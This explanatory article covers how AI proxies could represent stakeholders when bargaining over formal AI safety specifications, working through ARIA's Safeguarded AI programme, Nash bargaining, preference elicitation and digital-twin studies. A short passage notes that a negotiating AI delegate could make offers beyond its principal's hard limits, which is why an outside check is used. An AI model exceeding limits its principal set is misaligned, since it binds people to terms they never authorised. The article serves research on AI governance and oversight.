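# AI proxies for human stakeholders in bargaining over AI safety specifications

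## What does it mean for an AI proxy to bargain over a safety specification?

An AI proxy is a model, or an agent built on one, that stands in for one person or organisation, called its principal, in a collective decision. Its developers train it on what the principal has said and chosen so that it can predict how the principal would rank the options. A city could use proxies to consult residents who have no time for meetings, and a company could use one to negotiate a price.

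In AI safety, the idea has a narrower use. Some researchers want powerful AI systems to run only with a mathematical proof that they will stay within set limits. Somebody has to set those limits, and the people a system affects rarely agree on them. These stakeholders would have to bargain, perhaps for months, over documents that most of them cannot read. An AI proxy might do some of the bargaining for them.

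### What a proof leaves open

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes how to prove that an AI system meets a safety specification. The specification is a formal statement of what the system may and may not bring about, often an upper limit on the probability of some harm. The proof also requires a world model, which is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings and of how its actions change them. A verifier then checks the proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. For an AI system that runs an electricity grid, the world model would cover power stations, lines, weather and demand, and the specification might cap the yearly chance of a long blackout. The controller can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier accepts the proof.

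The same paper ranks possible specifications from 0, for no specification, to 7, for a text that encodes everything people might want in every context. A cap on blackouts sits at about level 3, along with other hand-written rules for narrow properties that a formal language handles fairly easily. "Never give harmful advice" would be much harder to write down, because people disagree about what counts as harm in edge cases.

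Even an easy specification contains choices that can't be settled by proof. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) gives a sample specification that compares two runs of the world model with the same unknowns, one with the AI controller in charge and one in which it does nothing. The probability that someone is harmed in the first run but would have been unharmed in the second must stay below 10^-4.

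A verifier can establish that a controller meets this condition, but the proof doesn't establish whether 10^-4 is the right number. Someone also had to decide what counts as harm, and to count only harm that doing nothing would have avoided, which excludes a blackout that would have happened anyway. The formula refers only to harm to "somebody", so a controller that cuts off the same district whenever supply runs short satisfies it as well as one that takes the districts in turn, provided the total probability is the same. Before any proof search starts, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it.

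Existing safety regulation has no agreed risk threshold to copy. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites a survey of official limits in other fields. The UK's Health and Safety Commission treats a risk of 10^-4 as unacceptable and 10^-6 as acceptable when firms transport dangerous substances. The Swiss Federal Office for the Environment sets the same two limits at 10^-9 and 10^-11 for fixed installations and tunnels. The hazards differ, and the units may too, so a gap of five orders of magnitude probably overstates the disagreement. Even so, both bodies very likely chose their numbers rather than discovered them. The usual methods are to look at what risks people already accept, copy another industry, or weigh costs against benefits, and each can favour a different party.

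The first condition in Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a guaranteed safe system is that the specification encodes society's risk criteria, "which should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats specifying behaviour and verifying it as separate research areas, and lists the balancing of competing preferences under specification. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) would also give stakeholders a say in whether the system should be built at all, and would leave the weight of each group's preferences to democratic decision. They accept that most of the public will not be experts, and suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could speak for the public. An AI proxy would be a new kind of intermediary in that role.

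### A hospital, a grid operator and one number

Suppose a grid operator wants an AI controller to run its network, and a hospital on that network has a say in the controller's safety specification. They agree on everything except p, the permitted yearly probability of a long blackout. Lowering p costs the operator money, because it needs more spare capacity and the controller has to forgo some trades, while raising p means the hospital has to rely on its generators more often.

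We can measure strictness on a scale x from 0 to 1, with p = 10^-(1+2x), so the limit is 10% at x = 0 and 0.1% at x = 1. Each party has a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the party prefers prospects with a higher expected number. The hospital's utility is x and the operator's is 1 − x. If they fail to agree, the result is the disagreement outcome, in which the operator does not deploy the controller and both parties get 0.

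An agreement is Pareto-optimal if no other available agreement would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Here, every step towards a stricter limit helps the hospital and hurts the operator by the same amount, so every x between 0 and 1 is Pareto-optimal, and the two parties need another principle to pick one.

The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement outcome. Both parties get 0 if they disagree, so the hospital gains x, the operator gains 1 − x, and the product is x(1 − x), or x − x². Its slope, 1 − 2x, is zero at x = 0.5, where the product peaks at 0.25. The product is 0.16 at x = 0.2 or x = 0.8, and 0 at x = 0 or x = 1. Putting x = 0.5 into the formula for p gives 10^-2, so the parties settle on a yearly blackout probability of 1%.

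This solution conveniently ignores the scale on which each party reports. If the hospital multiplies all its numbers by ten, every product grows tenfold and the maximum stays where it was. The solution can therefore be computed without an absolute measure of whether the hospital cares more than the operator, which a model trained on choices could hardly provide. Not everyone will consider this an advantage, because the formula has no place for the view that patients on ventilators matter more than the operator's margins.

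The answer depends on the shape of the utility functions. Setting the hospital's utility equal to x means that it values a cut from 10% to 1% as much as a cut from 1% to 0.1%. A hospital that cared only about the expected number of blackouts would value the first cut ten times as much, because its utility would fall in a straight line as p rises. With that utility also scaled from 0 to 1 and the operator's unchanged, the same calculation gives x of about 0.31 and p of about 2.4%. The answer also depends on what each side gets without a deal. Suppose the hospital's utility is x, as before, but the operator could carry on with human dispatchers and valued that at 0.2. The operator's gain from a deal would shrink to 0.8 − x, and the solution would move to x = 0.4, or p of about 1.6%. Anyone who builds a proxy for the hospital therefore has to get the shape of its utility function right and know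 the other side's fallback.

Once the parties agree on a number, the verifier can check whether a policy meets it, but only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in ten thousand per day, the chance that the model is wrong at least once in a year could be as high as about 3.6%. That is more than the 1% the two sides bargained over, so the hospital has good reason to bargain over the world model too.

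### The Open Agency Architecture

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early post that David Dalrymple wrote as davidad in 2022, gives the most explicit account of how learned preferences would enter such bargaining. It sketches a chain of AI services and human decisions that would end in a proven, deployed policy. The post is about systems powerful enough to change the course of the world, but the chain works the same way for a grid.

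An agenda-setting system first helps human representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation. AI services called modellers then write the world model, and people review their work much as programmers review code.

Next, AI services called elicitors help each person express what they want in the formal language of the world model. Some elicitors generate courses of events that satisfy everything the person has written down but that the person would still hate. For example, if the hospital has defined a long blackout as one of four hours or more, an elicitor might generate a year in which the power fails for three hours and fifty minutes every night, and the hospital would revise its definition.

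The results go into a store of preference models under version control, which programmers use to track edits to shared code. The preferences need version control because they refer to things in the world model, which keeps changing. When the modellers add the hospital's diesel generators, for example, the meaning of "the hospital loses power" changes, and somebody has to carry the old preferences over to the new model. The post calls this a rebase, after the analogous operation on code.

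A learning algorithm then searches for policies that do well under various weightings of the stated preferences, while a verified simulator supplies it with pessimistic cases. A bargaining solver calculates each stakeholder's utility from deploying each policy and selects a Pareto-optimal bargaining solution. The post does not specify which solution to use, so the Nash solution is one candidate among several. The solver may randomise, using random numbers from a public source that anyone can check. In the blackout case, this helps if the only two controllers with a valid proof are at x = 0 and x = 1. Choosing either one gives one party zero utility, whereas tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives each party an expected utility of 0.5.

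In a final review, stakeholders receive reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it, then decide whether the bargaining solution is ready to deploy. If they reject it, nothing is deployed. They might decide by weighted majority vote, or by another procedure that a weighted majority prefers.

In this design, people speak to the elicitors at the beginning and in the review at the end. The bargaining in between is arithmetic on their preference models. A hospital that dislikes the result can vote against it, but under a majority rule it may lose, and ten grid operators of equal weight would outvote it.

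In the discussion below the post, davidad gives two reasons to formalise preferences instead of asking people what they think of each plan. He says that the informal ways people judge outcomes are inconsistent, both between people and within one person, and that laws have done much good by drawing formal bright lines around definitely bad things. The specification would only have to limit some of the worst outcomes and secure a minimum of good ones, not capture everything anyone values. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation that Dalrymple proofread, Kolly and Segerie pass on the analogy that someone who understands nothing about music can still protect their hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

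Kolly and Segerie object that the plan puts a political bargain where other alignment researchers would try to give the AI the right goal. They say the bargain leaves unsettled who the stakeholders are (countries, companies, religions, future generations), who or what represents them, how much weight each one gets, and how to measure their gains and losses. The weights alone can decide the outcome. If the hospital has weight w and the operator has 1 − w, the weighted Nash solution maximises x^w multiplied by (1 − x)^(1−w), which peaks at x = w. A hospital with three quarters of the weight gets x = 0.75 and a limit of about 0.3%, so whoever sets the weights in effect sets the limit.

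In March 2024 Dalrymple added a note to the top of the post, calling it "largely outdated" and referring readers to a newer plan. By then Dalrymple was running a public research programme.

### What became of the plan at ARIA

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that backs speculative research, funds Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. In the programme's founding thesis, Dalrymple worries that a method for building AI systems that provably obey any specification is dangerous if the affected stakeholders have had too little influence on the specifications. Dalrymple proposed a "sociotechnical gate", a set of processes through which diverse groups would deliberate about acceptable risks, receive suggested quantitative bargaining solutions, and make the final decision on each deployment. Elicitation became part of the design of the human-computer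 interface. The elements of the 2022 sketch are still recognisable, with more weight on people talking to each other.

In October 2024, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals, offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months of work on this part. Its list of open problems included tools for collective deliberation about specifications and risk thresholds, and bargaining solutions for "irreconcilable differences" in stakeholders' goals and risk tolerances. It suggested using reinforcement learning to explore the Pareto frontier and find a policy that implements the bargaining solution in a reasonable number of iterations. The number of iterations matters because, with real controllers and dozens of objectives, each point on the frontier may take a training run. The blackout example doesn't show this problem because it has only one number to settle, which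 makes the frontier easy to draw.

ARIA funded six teams. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, Markus Brill leads a project on aggregating safety preferences, and Aviv Ovadya leads one on deliberative AI specifications. The other teams work on topics such as law-following AI and privacy-preserving verification.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, including Brill, 2026) bears directly on the blackout problem. It examines which options a society should consent to, given what its members think. One example is which actions an autonomous energy grid may take without human approval. Each voter reports a utility for every option and which options they find acceptable. The method returns a set of permitted options, which may be empty, and leaves the choice among them for later.

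Their rule for protecting minorities lets a group of voters block an option if no member approves of it and the share of all options that every member prefers to it exceeds one minus the group's share of the electorate. In the blackout case each party is half the electorate, so the hospital can block an option it disapproves of if more than half the scale is better for it, which is true of any x below 0.5. The operator can do the same above 0.5. If the hospital approves of any x from 0.3 upwards and the operator approves of any x up to 0.6, then every x from 0.3 to 0.6 has collective consent, which corresponds to a blackout limit between about 2.5% and 0.6%. If the hospital approved only of x from 0.7 upwards, it could still block only options below 0.5, and would have to accept the range from 0.5 to 0.6 despite disapproving of it.

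If both parties reject everything, the one option left is x = 0.5, which is also the Nash solution. The match is partly luck, because the rule counts options by how much of the scale they take up. If the parties had laid out the same limits along p instead of x, the halfway mark would have fallen at about 5%, but the Nash solution would have stayed the same because it depends only on utilities.

Meanwhile, the programme around this work dropped its plan to pay a dedicated team to train AI systems to use its tools, cancelling the selection shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview of 28 November 2025, Dalrymple explained that commercial AI models had improved faster than expected, and the programme now expected them to gain those abilities anyway. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, gives a second reason in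 *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026: a timely international consensus that powerful AI should run only behind proven safeguards had become less likely. She writes that the change released £18 million earmarked for fine-tuning models, which now supports the mathematical toolkit.

After the change, Ammann still wants preference aggregation, with processes for diverse stakeholders to deliberate over acceptable risks and specifications, and quantitative bargaining solutions for their preferences, including when information about those preferences is partial or uncertain. This matters for proxies because a learned preference model always gives partial information. If it is unclear whether the hospital's utility follows x or falls linearly with p, the solver has no basis for choosing between proposing 1% and 2.4%. It could average over the two possibilities, guard against the worse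 error, or have someone ask the hospital, but the thesis doesn't specify a method.

ARIA also dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems, although energy grids remain on its list of possible domains. As of November 2026, its *Safeguarded AI* programme page describes eight new projects, sharing £22 million, that test AI-written proofs for software and hardware security. Dalrymple stays on as technical adviser. In the near future, the programme will therefore work with specifications that engineers can mostly agree on, and its first test will not be a conflict like the one between the hospital and the operator.

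### Three jobs for a proxy

The word "proxy" covers at least three different machines, and evidence about one of them does not automatically hold for the others.

In the Open Agency Architecture, a proxy is a utility function that a solver takes as input. It makes no offers and stays fixed during the bargaining. The hospital's proxy, for example, is the function x. Proxies have the same role in ARIA's bargaining solutions when a model, rather than a person, supplies the preferences. Voters in Dong and colleagues' method report their own preferences, but a preference model could supply the same kind of report, consisting of a number for each option and a cut-off for what is acceptable. This kind of proxy fails when its numbers are wrong. Because the solver uses only those numbers, being persuasive gives a proxy no advantage.

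A proxy can also be a simulated participant in a deliberation. It reads what others write, argues, and responds to drafts as its principal would. The hospital's proxy might explain how long the generators last and what happens in intensive care when they fail. The "digital representatives" of Jarrett and colleagues are proxies of this kind, as are the agents on Habermolt, a deliberation platform. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) also assume this kind of proxy in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. The numbers may never appear in the deliberation. The group's text emerges from the conversation, so the proxy must say the right things and give way at the right moments.

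The proxy can also be an agent that makes and accepts offers within limits its principal has set. The hospital's agent might open at x = 0.9, concede in steps, and have authority to sign anything above 0.4. Krier's essay on bargaining between personal agents concerns agents of this kind, as does ARIA's separate Scaling Trust programme. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of AI advisers, coaches and delegates in negotiation, describes a way to keep such an agent within its limits. The user enters hard limits in a structured form before the delegate starts, and ordinary program code checks each offer against them. The check has to run outside the language model because a model told to be cooperative and close deals quickly could make an offer beyond the limits. The agent needs some bargaining skill as well as a good estimate of its principal's utility, since a proxy with a perfect preference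 model could still settle for x = 0.4 where the hospital's own lawyer would have got 0.6.

Proposals can combine these roles. Simulated participants could decide through deliberation which harms belong in the specification, and a solver could then set the numbers. ARIA's theses include both deliberation and bargaining solutions, so they allow for this combination, though they refer to stakeholders and not to machines that replace them.

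Searches up to early December 2026 found no project in which learned proxies, in any of the three roles, had bargained over a formal safety specification. The study by Anthis and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, comes closest, since its proxies deliberated about AI safety policy. Each agent first interviewed the person it would represent, or a simulated persona in the early experiments. The agents then discussed the policy in rounds, each sending one message per round, while another agent, the Policy Writer, revised a draft.

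In the first version, the agents had to write a policy in ordinary language on how to govern swarms of AI agents. In 1,000 such deliberations, they agreed by the earliest round at which the process could stop, and the simulated personas were readily satisfied with the text. Anthis and colleagues concluded that the task did not bring out real disagreement. They replaced it with one in which the agents had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities, so that more for one meant less for another. The agents then disagreed, and some gained more power than others in ways that a utility function in a solver could not. Over 5,947 simulated deliberations, the final budget came closer to a persona's own wishes when its agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less, gave figures or spoke later. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than those built on the other four models.

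In another experiment, 746 people took part in three versions of the budget process. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when they sent an agent, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and then wrote the policy alone. The participants who spoke for themselves were in discussions with AI agents, so the experiment does not show how using proxies compares with a discussion entirely among people.

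A budget is like the blackout limit in that one side's gain is the other's loss. But the study had no world model or verifier, and its procedure didn't let agents walk out, so there was no disagreement outcome to bargain against. Its first version may hold the more useful warning for specification writers, which is that agents who immediately agree on a paragraph about keeping the grid "adequately reliable" might not agree at all on a value for p.

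## How is a model of one person's preferences built?

In the blackout bargain, the hospital's utility was x by assumption. A real hospital has no such formula, so whoever builds its proxy has to work one out from what people there say and do.

A developer can model one person's preferences in two main ways. The first is to ask the person to choose between pairs of options and fit a utility function to the answers. This produces a short list of numbers, which a bargaining solver needs as input. The second is to give a language model the person's interviews, survey answers or past statements, in the prompt or by further training (fine-tuning), and have it answer as that person would. This produces a digital twin, which can also argue and respond to drafts.

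### Fitting a utility function to choices

Suppose a resident on the same grid compares 100 pairs of draft specifications. In each pair, one draft allows a tenth of the other's blackout risk but leads to a higher electricity bill. This tenfold cut in risk counts as one unit of strictness. The resident picks the stricter draft 73 times.

Someone with fixed preferences who never made a mistake would not split their answers like this, so the model has to allow for noise. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of choosing A over B depends on the difference in their utilities:

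P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

The formula gives a probability of 50% when the utilities are equal, and a wider gap moves it towards 0 or 100% along an S-shaped logistic curve. If each unit of strictness adds w to the resident's utility, the best estimate of w is the value that makes the formula give 73%, which is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0. The standard error is 1/√(100 × 0.73 × 0.27), about 0.23, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.55 to 1.44. The resident would choose the stricter draft 63% of the time at the bottom of that range and 81% at the top. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many answers.

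Because real options differ in several ways at once, developers describe each option by a list of features, learn a weight for each feature, and use the weighted sum as the utility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the general version of the logistic model, which adds a parameter for how reliably the person picks the better option. Choices alone can't separate that parameter from the size of the utilities, because a careless person with strong preferences answers much like a careful person with weak ones. This doesn't affect the Nash solution, which doesn't depend on the scale of each party's utilities. The solution does depend on how the disagreement outcome compares with the other options, so some of the questions must offer "no controller at all" as a choice.

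Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, lists habit, fatigue, context and strategy as reasons why behaviour may not reveal preferences, and gives the example of doctors whose prescribing changes as they tire during the day. Strategy is the obvious worry in a bargain, because a hospital that knows its answers will train its negotiator has a reason to exaggerate its preferences.

### Why the questions have to include gambles

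Suppose the hospital's utility is x^a and the developer wants to find a. For any positive a, the hospital prefers the stricter of any two limits. If it answers without error, no number of choices between fixed limits will reveal a.

A choice between a sure outcome and a gamble can help reveal a. For example, the hospital might choose between a sure blackout limit of about 1.9% (x = 0.36) and a coin toss that sets the limit at either 0.1% (x = 1) or 10% (x = 0). The toss has an expected utility of 0.5 whatever a is. If a = 1, the sure limit has a utility of 0.36, so the hospital should choose the toss. If a = 0.5, the sure limit has a utility of √0.36 = 0.6, so the hospital should take it.

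The developer can then raise or lower the sure limit until the hospital finds it just as good as the gamble. If that happens at x = 0.25, then a = 0.5. The developer can also measure utility this way without assuming a formula. The worst limit gets a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The utility of any limit in between is the probability q at which the hospital finds that limit just as good as a gamble that gives the best limit with probability q and the worst otherwise. The Nash solution requires utility in this sense, which is the sense used in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 theorem. In the blackout bargain, changing a from 1 to 0.5 would move the agreed limit from 1% to about 2.2%, so the hospital would get a worse deal because of its caution about gambles.

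When the hospital's answers are noisy, how often it picks the stricter limit at different points on the scale measures how reliably it tells two limits apart. That may have little to do with its attitude to risk, so the curve can't safely be read off those frequencies. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar point about choosing patients for treatment. If people favour a young patient over an old one with probability 0.9, it doesn't follow that society values the young patient nine times as much.

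Answers to questions about gambles can be unreliable because, as Tan and colleagues note, people misjudge very high and very low probabilities, and their choices shift with how a question frames gains and losses. A coin toss is easy to understand, but the two possible limits are themselves small probabilities. A toss between a 10% and a 0.1% chance of a blackout amounts to a 5.05% chance, so a hospital that cared only about the expected number of blackouts should take the guaranteed 1.9% limit instead. It seems fair to tell the hospital this before it answers, though doing so may change the answer.

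### Models that voted

Researchers had learned models voting in people's place before language models could negotiate. They called it virtual democracy.

Noothigattu and colleagues used 18.25 million comparisons from 1.3 million people on Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. For each person, they fitted a linear utility function over 23 features, such as the number of people at risk and whether they were crossing legally, using a model similar to Bradley-Terry but with normally distributed noise. Running 1.3 million models would take too long in a car, so they averaged the weights into a single model. It chose the same option as a vote based on the individual models in 98.2% of test cases with two options and 95.1% with ten.

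That result concerns the averaging step. Noothigattu and colleagues could not check the whole system, because nobody knew what the 1.3 million people would have decided together. They tested the learning step by simulating groups of 20 voters choosing among five options. The learned models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% after 100, whereas the real visitors had answered about 14 each.

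In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked much more patiently with far fewer people. Their partner was 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Over a year, 23 people from among the charity's staff, volunteer drivers, donors and recipient organisations helped to design an algorithm for deciding who gets each donation. The clients who ate the food took no part, and staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them.

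In a study by Lee and colleagues, each participant first answered 40 to 50 random comparisons between possible recipients, who differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and the date of their last donation. The researchers fitted a linear model to each participant's answers, which predicted better than the neural networks and decision trees they also tried. In a second session, participants wrote their own scoring rules for the same factors. The 15 participants who remained later compared their two models without knowing which was which, and saw the cases where the models disagreed with each other or with them. Ten chose the model fitted to their answers.

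The method affected the views people expressed. When comparing options, one staff member thought about daily operations and gave weight to travel time, but the scoring rule they wrote favoured poor neighbourhoods. A recipient's representative preferred his own rule, which predicted 76% of his choices, to a learned model that predicted 90%, because he thought policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case decisions. How well a model represented someone therefore depended on more than how accurately it predicted their choices.

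For each donation, every model ranked the possible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings. In a Borda count with three options, a voter's first choice gets two points, the second choice gets one point and the last gets none. The participants thought that votes should depend on people's roles, and on average gave the charity's staff 46% of the voting power, recipients 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. A test on 1,760 past donations used all 23 models, including those of the eight people who had dropped out before choosing between their two models. In this test, the algorithm spread food more evenly than the human dispatchers had, with a Gini index of 42 against 68 (0 means perfect equality), and the median trip was slightly shorter. The system shows a dispatcher the top twelve recipients and leaves the final decision to them.

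*Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to use a Borda count when the votes are noisy predictions. It proves that if one option leads another by a moderate margin in people's true rankings, the chance that a Borda count reverses the two shrinks exponentially with the number of voters. Rules that follow pairwise majorities can fail even when the margins are large. The Borda count's protection depends on having many voters, though, and the blackout bargain has only two parties.

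*WeBuildAI* includes a table of results for 14 people on 50 fresh comparisons, in which the learned food-donation models average 83% accuracy and range from 56% to 94%. Kahng and colleagues give a higher figure for the models' accuracy, about 90%.

Later methods need less input from the voter. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) estimates an absent voter's weights from the options they approved in earlier votes, without requiring any comparisons. In *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) study models that fill in missing votes on deliberation platforms such as Polis, where no participant can read every statement. They found that models with similar accuracy on individual votes could differ substantially in how well they preserved the pattern of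 agreement and conflict across the group.

None of these systems would produce the inputs a Nash solver requires. A Borda count uses only rankings. The Moral Machine options contained no probabilities of harm, and Noothigattu and colleagues list this as a limitation.

### Choosing the next question

People tire of comparisons, so it makes sense to ask the most informative ones first. Suppose the developer thinks a is either 0.5 or 1. Asking the hospital to choose between a sure x = 0.6 and the coin toss is useless, because it would take the sure limit in both cases. At x = 0.36, the hospital's choice would depend on which value of a is correct, so one reliable answer is enough to identify it. Choosing questions this way, based on the answers so far, is called active learning.

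*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested active learning on simulated people who answered up to 50 comparisons. It beat random questions when the noise was small and the model had roughly the right form. It sometimes did no better than random questions, or did worse, when the simulated person's preferences changed partway through and the options had ten features instead of five. This happened because the later questions were based on early answers that no longer matched the person's preferences. Active learning also lost much of its advantage when the person used if-then rules that a linear model couldn't represent, or relied on features that the model didn't include.

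These conditions are awkward for a safety specification because the questions are about harms that people have probably never had to rank. A sensible precaution would be to mix in some random questions and repeat a few of the early ones.

Several methods from 2026 refine how questions are chosen. Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, show theoretically that choosing questions by expected information gain is a more efficient way to search for a group's preferences than choosing them at random. *GUIDE* (2026) uses a language model to help write the questions, and selects those expected to most reduce uncertainty about how the person ranks the options. *VISTA* (2026) selects the survey questions most useful for predicting the answers it needs, and stops at a different point for each person. It would skip questions about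 electricity prices if the answers did not help predict the hospital's view of blackouts.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, a 2026 paper on new users, starts from the complete preference profiles of other people. The system learns which preferences tend to go together, so it can use one answer from a new user to infer preferences on topics nobody has raised. This reduces the number of questions needed, but until the user has answered enough of them, the model mostly reflects other people's preferences. It could miss the needs of a hospital with unusually old generators unless someone asked about the generators.

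### Giving a language model the person's record

A developer who takes the second route may not need to design any features. The simplest method is to put an interview transcript in the prompt, as Anthis and colleagues' agents did in effect when they interviewed the people they would represent. The principal can read the transcript and correct it. Fine-tuning instead changes the language model's weights using examples of the person's answers, which leaves the principal nothing comparable to check. *VISTA* combines the two routes. It first infers a compact numerical description of someone's values from a few survey answers, then uses that description to steer a language model.

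*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a 2026 thesis on digital twins, tests whether such a model can predict a citizen's preferences on policy proposals the citizen has not evaluated. This test suits bargaining, where new drafts keep appearing and a twin that could only repeat known answers would be of little use.

A twin can also supply numbers to a solver. The developer gives it the same comparisons and gambles that a person would get, and fits the same utility function. A twin could answer 10,000 comparisons, far more than a person could before tiring, and this would shrink the interval around w from about 0.44 on either side to 0.04. But the interval would be for the twin's w, which may differ from the hospital's. If the language model had filled gaps in the hospital's record with what hospitals usually say, more questions would only measure that guess more precisely.

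### From an opinion to a clause

A specification can refer only to things that exist in the world model. Suppose the hospital thinks that patients on ventilators must not lose power. Someone has to define "lose power", for example as the intensive care unit getting no power from the grid or the generators for longer than the ventilators' batteries last. "Must not" has to become a limit on probability, because no grid can reduce the risk to zero. The clause might then require the chance of such an event in any year to stay below p. Test cases like those davidad's elicitors would generate can expose a bad definition. The preference model is used once there is a p to bargain over.

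Some preferences are about the order of events. The hospital may tolerate one long blackout but not a second before it has refuelled its generators. Tan and colleagues point out that a score added up moment by moment can't express this preference unless the description of each moment includes the relevant history, in this case how much fuel is left. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens before, after or until something else, can express it directly. *GUIDE* addresses a related problem by adding symbolic rules to its numerical weights to capture conditional preferences that no weight can.

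Other opinions have to be expressed as a curve. In his call for proposals at ARIA, Dalrymple asked for ways to elicit "societal risk curves", which plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation already use them. With such a curve, a stakeholder can accept small accidents at one frequency and insist that large ones be far rarer. Dalrymple also cited *WeBuildAI* and the work of Keswani and colleagues as examples of tools for collective decisions about specifications.

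Whoever picks a model's features decides part of the outcome in advance. Lee and colleagues kept the factors that stakeholders mentioned most often and for which reliable data existed. They left out the recipients' addresses and types of organisation, which might have prompted biased assumptions about the clients' race, age or gender. That was probably wise, but it meant that no participant could express a preference about either factor.

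### When the principal is an organisation

When a survey is sent to a hospital, its finance director, intensive care consultants and patients' representatives answer for it, and they may disagree. Employees who had been allocating donations at the charity 412 Food Rescue found from their models that they weighted poverty, income and food access differently, and that some favoured mid-sized recipients while others favoured large ones.

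A developer could model the organisation's official position instead. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* treats a political party's speeches, votes and policy documents as evidence of what the party wants. A hospital's board minutes, contracts and emergency plans show what it has committed to, but they serve other purposes and may not cover the question under negotiation. Alternatively, the developer could model several people at the hospital and combine the models, which requires a voting rule and weights before the bargaining with the operator starts. Modelling only the person with authority to sign is simpler, but it leaves out what everyone else knows.

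Researchers also disagree about which organisations should count as stakeholders. Bachmann and colleagues exclude the company that controls or develops the AI system from the stakeholders in their formal model. Lee and colleagues included the charity that would run the algorithm because its staff understood the logistics, and the other participants then gave it the largest share of the vote. Under Bachmann and colleagues' rule, the grid operator might have no proxy in the blackout bargain.

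### Values that people will not trade

Every method described so far assumes that the principal can compare any two options. Tan and colleagues object that people sometimes can't. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option without considering them equally good. They call this a preferential gap, and cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in people. They conclude that a utility function can at best approximate a person's preferences.

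The grid controller might prevent more blackouts if it had live access to patient data, but the hospital's ethics committee may have no rate at which it would trade privacy for electricity. If a developer makes the committee choose anyway, its answers may split evenly, and a Bradley-Terry model will assign the two options equal utility. A person who is truly indifferent will accept any small improvement to one option as a tie-breaker, but someone with a preferential gap won't. A solver that treats the gap as indifference could give up the patients' privacy for a trivial gain elsewhere.

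One reply is to take some things out of the bargain by setting hard limits. The hospital could ban access to patient data and refuse any blackout limit laxer than x = 0.3, about 2.5%, leaving the utility function to cover the rest. Hard limits fit naturally into a specification, and a verifier can check them. But they make it more likely that the parties fail to agree. If the operator refuses anything stricter than x = 0.2, no blackout limit is acceptable to both. Each limit also removes options that the party setting it dislikes, so both sides have a reason to declare more limits than they really have.

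Another possibility is a strict order of priority, with patient safety first and money used only to break ties. This works badly for probabilities because they are almost never exactly equal. The hospital would have to favor any expense, however large, that cut the risk from 0.1% to 0.0999%.

A designer can also let the model leave some comparisons open, using a partial ranking or a range of utilities instead of a single number. Tan and colleagues favour representations that make such hard choices explicit. But the solver may then no longer return a single answer. If the hospital can say only that a lies between 0.5 and 1, the Nash solution could be any blackout limit from about 2.2% down to 1%, and people have to choose one.

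## When does an AI proxy count as faithful?

Suppose the hospital's proxy has agreed to a yearly blackout limit of 1%, and the hospital's board wants to know whether the proxy represented it properly. The board could read the transcript and check that the proxy said what its own negotiator would have said. It could ask whether the negotiator would have agreed to the same limit. Or it could decide whether it approves of the limit.

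These checks measure fidelity by the proxy's conduct, the result it obtains, or the principal's endorsement. A proxy can do well by one standard and badly by another.

### Where the standards come apart

Training a proxy to sound more like its principal can make it worse at predicting them. For *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) built digital twins of 710 people who had held video calls with strangers. The twins of two people held a simulated first conversation, and a language model given each person's profile then rated how much that person would like the other. These ratings correlated at 0.28 with how much the real pair liked each other after a real call. When Ye and colleagues trained the twins on recorded speech and steered each one towards its owner's manner, the correlation fell to 0.09.

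The experiment suggests that training a twin to imitate someone's voice may not improve its judgement, which is what a bargaining solver needs. It doesn't show that a good imitation would do harm, because the training also damaged the conversations. A speaker repeated a whole sentence in 69% of calls, up from 6%. Even the unaltered twins identified which of two people liked the other more in only 53% to 54% of pairs, little better than guessing.

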